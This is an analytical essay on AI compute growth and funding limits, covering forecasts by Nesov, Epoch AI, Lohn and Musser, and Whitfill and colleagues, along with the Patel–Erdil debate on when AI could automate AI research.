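The five-year delay is longer than a simple reading of the rule would suggest. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster only to about 2032. The delay grows if investors wait for results at every step. If they wait after each tenfold increase, the first takes one extra year and the second takes two, and the cluster arrives in about 2033. If they wait after each 2.2-fold increase, it arrives in about 2036. The forecast is therefore quite sensitive to how often investors wait. It also depends on the extra lead time, which Epoch AI puts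 at a year in one place and eight months in another, and says could be as short as four months.

Investors don't seem to be waiting much so far. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capital expenditure for the year. Companies can overlap the lead times by ordering several steps ahead, but they will lose more if demand falls short. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, from about $16 billion to $50 billion, faster than the trend Epoch AI had extrapolated.

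There are still some delays. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Meta's Hyperion data center was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. But Elon Musk's AI company built Colossus 1 in 122 days. One year of fast growth is a weak test of a forecast about the early 2030s, but it counts against the idea that investors would pause after each step.

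### Nesov's projection

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion from the cost of training systems, meaning the hardware that can work on one training run.

| Year | Training system | Cost of system | Largest run it allows (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4 billion to $5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
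| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 billion to $28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Extrapolated | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | Extrapolated | $770 billion | not given |

Nesov thought companies could barely afford the 2028 training system, and could not afford the 2030 one unless AI first became a transformative commercial success. The slowdown would therefore come around 2027 to 2029. Until then, the compute of a training system grows about 3.55-fold a year, or 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Once funding stops rising, compute grows only as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. Nesov later accepted that growth of about 1.55-fold a year after 2028 was plausible, since companies would still get somewhat richer.

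Text could run short at about the same time. Nesov estimates that a model might need 400 trillion tokens to make the best use of 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, so the shortage would become serious only with the next generation of training systems. Reinforcement learning needs less text, so this constraint is less certain than the financial one.

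The hardware has roughly kept to Nesov's schedule. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which Nesov used for the 2026 row, had reached 824 megawatts by November. Nesov doubted that anyone would finish a five-gigawatt site by 2028 and thought two gigawatts more likely, which is close to what Microsoft plans in Wisconsin. In a later post, Nesov estimates that leading developers will go from two gigawatts at the end of 2025 to perhaps ten at the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is similar.

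Training runs haven't kept up with the hardware. The most expensive known run cost about $400 million and probably used a tenth or a twentieth of the 4 × 10²⁷ operations that Abilene could provide. Developers have put most of their new capacity into experiments and serving customers. If funding levels off, they could still make their final runs larger for a few years by taking compute from other uses. Epoch AI makes a similar point. However, a developer that cut its experiments would have fewer new methods to use in the larger run.

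### An earlier forecast of a slowdown

People have forecast before that AI would soon outgrow its funding. In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) found that the compute used by the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 should have cost more than $450 million, and by June 2026 a single run would have cost more than US GDP. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost of a run would have passed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break well before 2026 and might already have done so.

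They were right about the trend. By July 2026, the most expensive known training run had cost less than their trendline implied for the end of 2021. Growth slowed only to about fourfold a year, though, and AI progress did not noticeably suffer. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025.

Lohn and Musser's technical concerns have also held up poorly. They wrote that traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. One of the largest models at the time had used 4,480 chips, while Colossus 1 has more than 220,000. They also expected developers to shift from building larger models to adapting existing ones for particular uses, but within about a year OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and investment surged.

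Forecasters can mistake the end of one growth rate for the end of growth. Nesov's forecast is less vulnerable to this error because it assumes a much lower rate and costs are already close to what the largest companies can pay. It could still be wrong in the same way if AI revenue grows enough to pay for the next step.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to translate slower compute growth into later capabilities. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends on its training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

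Y = F(A·C)

They take the growth of efficiency from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, and k is a constant. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k·A^(−β)·E^λ. If E grows at a steady rate g, this growth rate settles at a constant, because it falls when A grows too quickly and rises when A grows too slowly. It is constant only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ·g, so efficiency ends up growing at (λ/β)·g.

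Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If efficiency did too, F has to be a power law, so that Y is proportional to (A·C)^γ for some constant γ. If training compute and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

where the growth rates are logarithmic. Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

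Suppose growth in compute falls from 3.5-fold a year to the 1.55-fold that Nesov found plausible. Compute would then take 2.86 times as long to double (the ratio of the logarithms, 1.25 and 0.44). If growth in AI time horizons slows by the same factor, their doubling time rises from seven months to 20. Going from a time horizon of one working day to one working month (167 hours) takes about 4.4 doublings, or two and a half years at the old rate and more than seven at the new one.

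### The test and the delays

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Like Ho and colleagues, they compared models within a family to isolate the effect of compute. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families.

A single slope roughly fits all the groups. It accounted for 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the line flattens somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements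 of Llama were less careful than usual.

The forecast combines the model with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI is forecast to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

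Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. In the worked example, milestones reached before 2028 aren't delayed, and each doubling still needed when the slowdown begins takes 13 extra months. If a model's horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, reaching any milestone at 80% takes 2.3 more doublings than at 50%, which adds 30 months to the delay.

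Developers' spending hasn't yet slowed in the way the forecast supposes. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This doesn't refute the forecast, which didn't predict a slowdown by now. But if the projections from 2025 turn out too low, the delays will be shorter or start later.

### How far to trust the model

The historical record can't show that compute caused the progress. Time horizons, compute, the number of researchers and the field's experience all grew steadily over the same years. Wright's law has the same problem when production grows at a constant rate. The comparison within model families is better evidence about training compute, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. That part of the result comes from the second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues chose partly for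 simplicity.

Their equation leaves out research labor, so it rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without more compute. In an appendix, they add labor with an exponent of 0.67, against 0.33 for experimental compute. With their figures, one can calculate the doubling time after compute growth falls from 3.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year.

| Growth of research labor | Doubling time of the time horizon |
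|---|---|
| Labor left out of the model | 20 months |
| 1.6-fold a year, the recent growth of OpenAI's staff | 16 months |
| 8.6-fold a year | 7 months |

No company can hire people fast enough to reach the last row, but AI systems that do research might supply the labor. This version of the model assumes that labor can partly replace compute. If researchers instead need more or larger experiments to make progress, extra labor won't help, and the doubling time stays near 20 months. Existing estimates of how well labor replaces compute conflict too much to show which is right.

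METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. If compute starts out growing fourfold a year, proportionality would require it to grow sixteenfold a year to double the pace of improvement, and Anthropic's spending has grown far more slowly than that. However, late adoption of reinforcement learning could explain a temporary burst, so one company's acceleration is not enough to reject proportionality.

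Other errors would make the delays longer. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further increase in compute improves models less. Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with a curve that allows for this, and the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They also assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate. Chip sales pay for much of the research that lowers the cost of computing, so flat spending on AI hardware could slow that decline.

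We can be more confident that a slowdown would delay AI progress than about how long the delay would be. Less compute means fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and nobody has shown that better methods can fully make up for both. But the estimates of a four- or seven-year delay depend on a spending path from 2025, a slope estimated from two model families, and the assumption that AI won't speed up AI research.

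### Patel and Erdil

Two recent forecasts differ over that last assumption. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

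The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates their disagreement, because full automation requires more than matching experts. AI could outperform every scientist while people still did much of the physical work. The fairest comparison is between their forecasts for the next two or three years, when Patel expects a research breakthrough that Erdil considers possible but unlikely.

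A funding slowdown around 2028 would affect the two forecasts differently. If Patel is right, AI will match the best AI researchers before or just as compute growth slows, and the AI's own research could then offset some of the slowdown. If AI falls short of that by 2028, later progress would have to rely on slower compute growth, and a date such as 2040 would be much more plausible.

Both views allow for progress while compute is still growing fourfold a year, so that progress can't easily tell us which is right. A developer whose compute growth has slowed would provide better evidence. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a drop from fourfold to twofold growth a year would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months. A doubling time close to 14 months after such a drop would favor Erdil's view, while one that stayed near seven months for a year or two would favor Patel's, especially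 if AI systems led most of the research.

Performance on open-ended work would also help show which forecast is right. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so rapid progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction or running a company. Patel's forecast requires the gains to spread to such work soon. Naam found in October 2026 that time horizons on real tasks inside AI companies lagged far behind those on benchmarks. If that continues, the longer forecast becomes more likely.

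Revenue is a slower test. AI that matched the best experts in every field would be worth far more to buyers than today's models, so developers' revenue should rise steeply enough to pay for further growth in compute. If revenue levels off while models keep setting records in mathematics, investors will have less reason to fund the $140 billion training system that Nesov projected for 2028.
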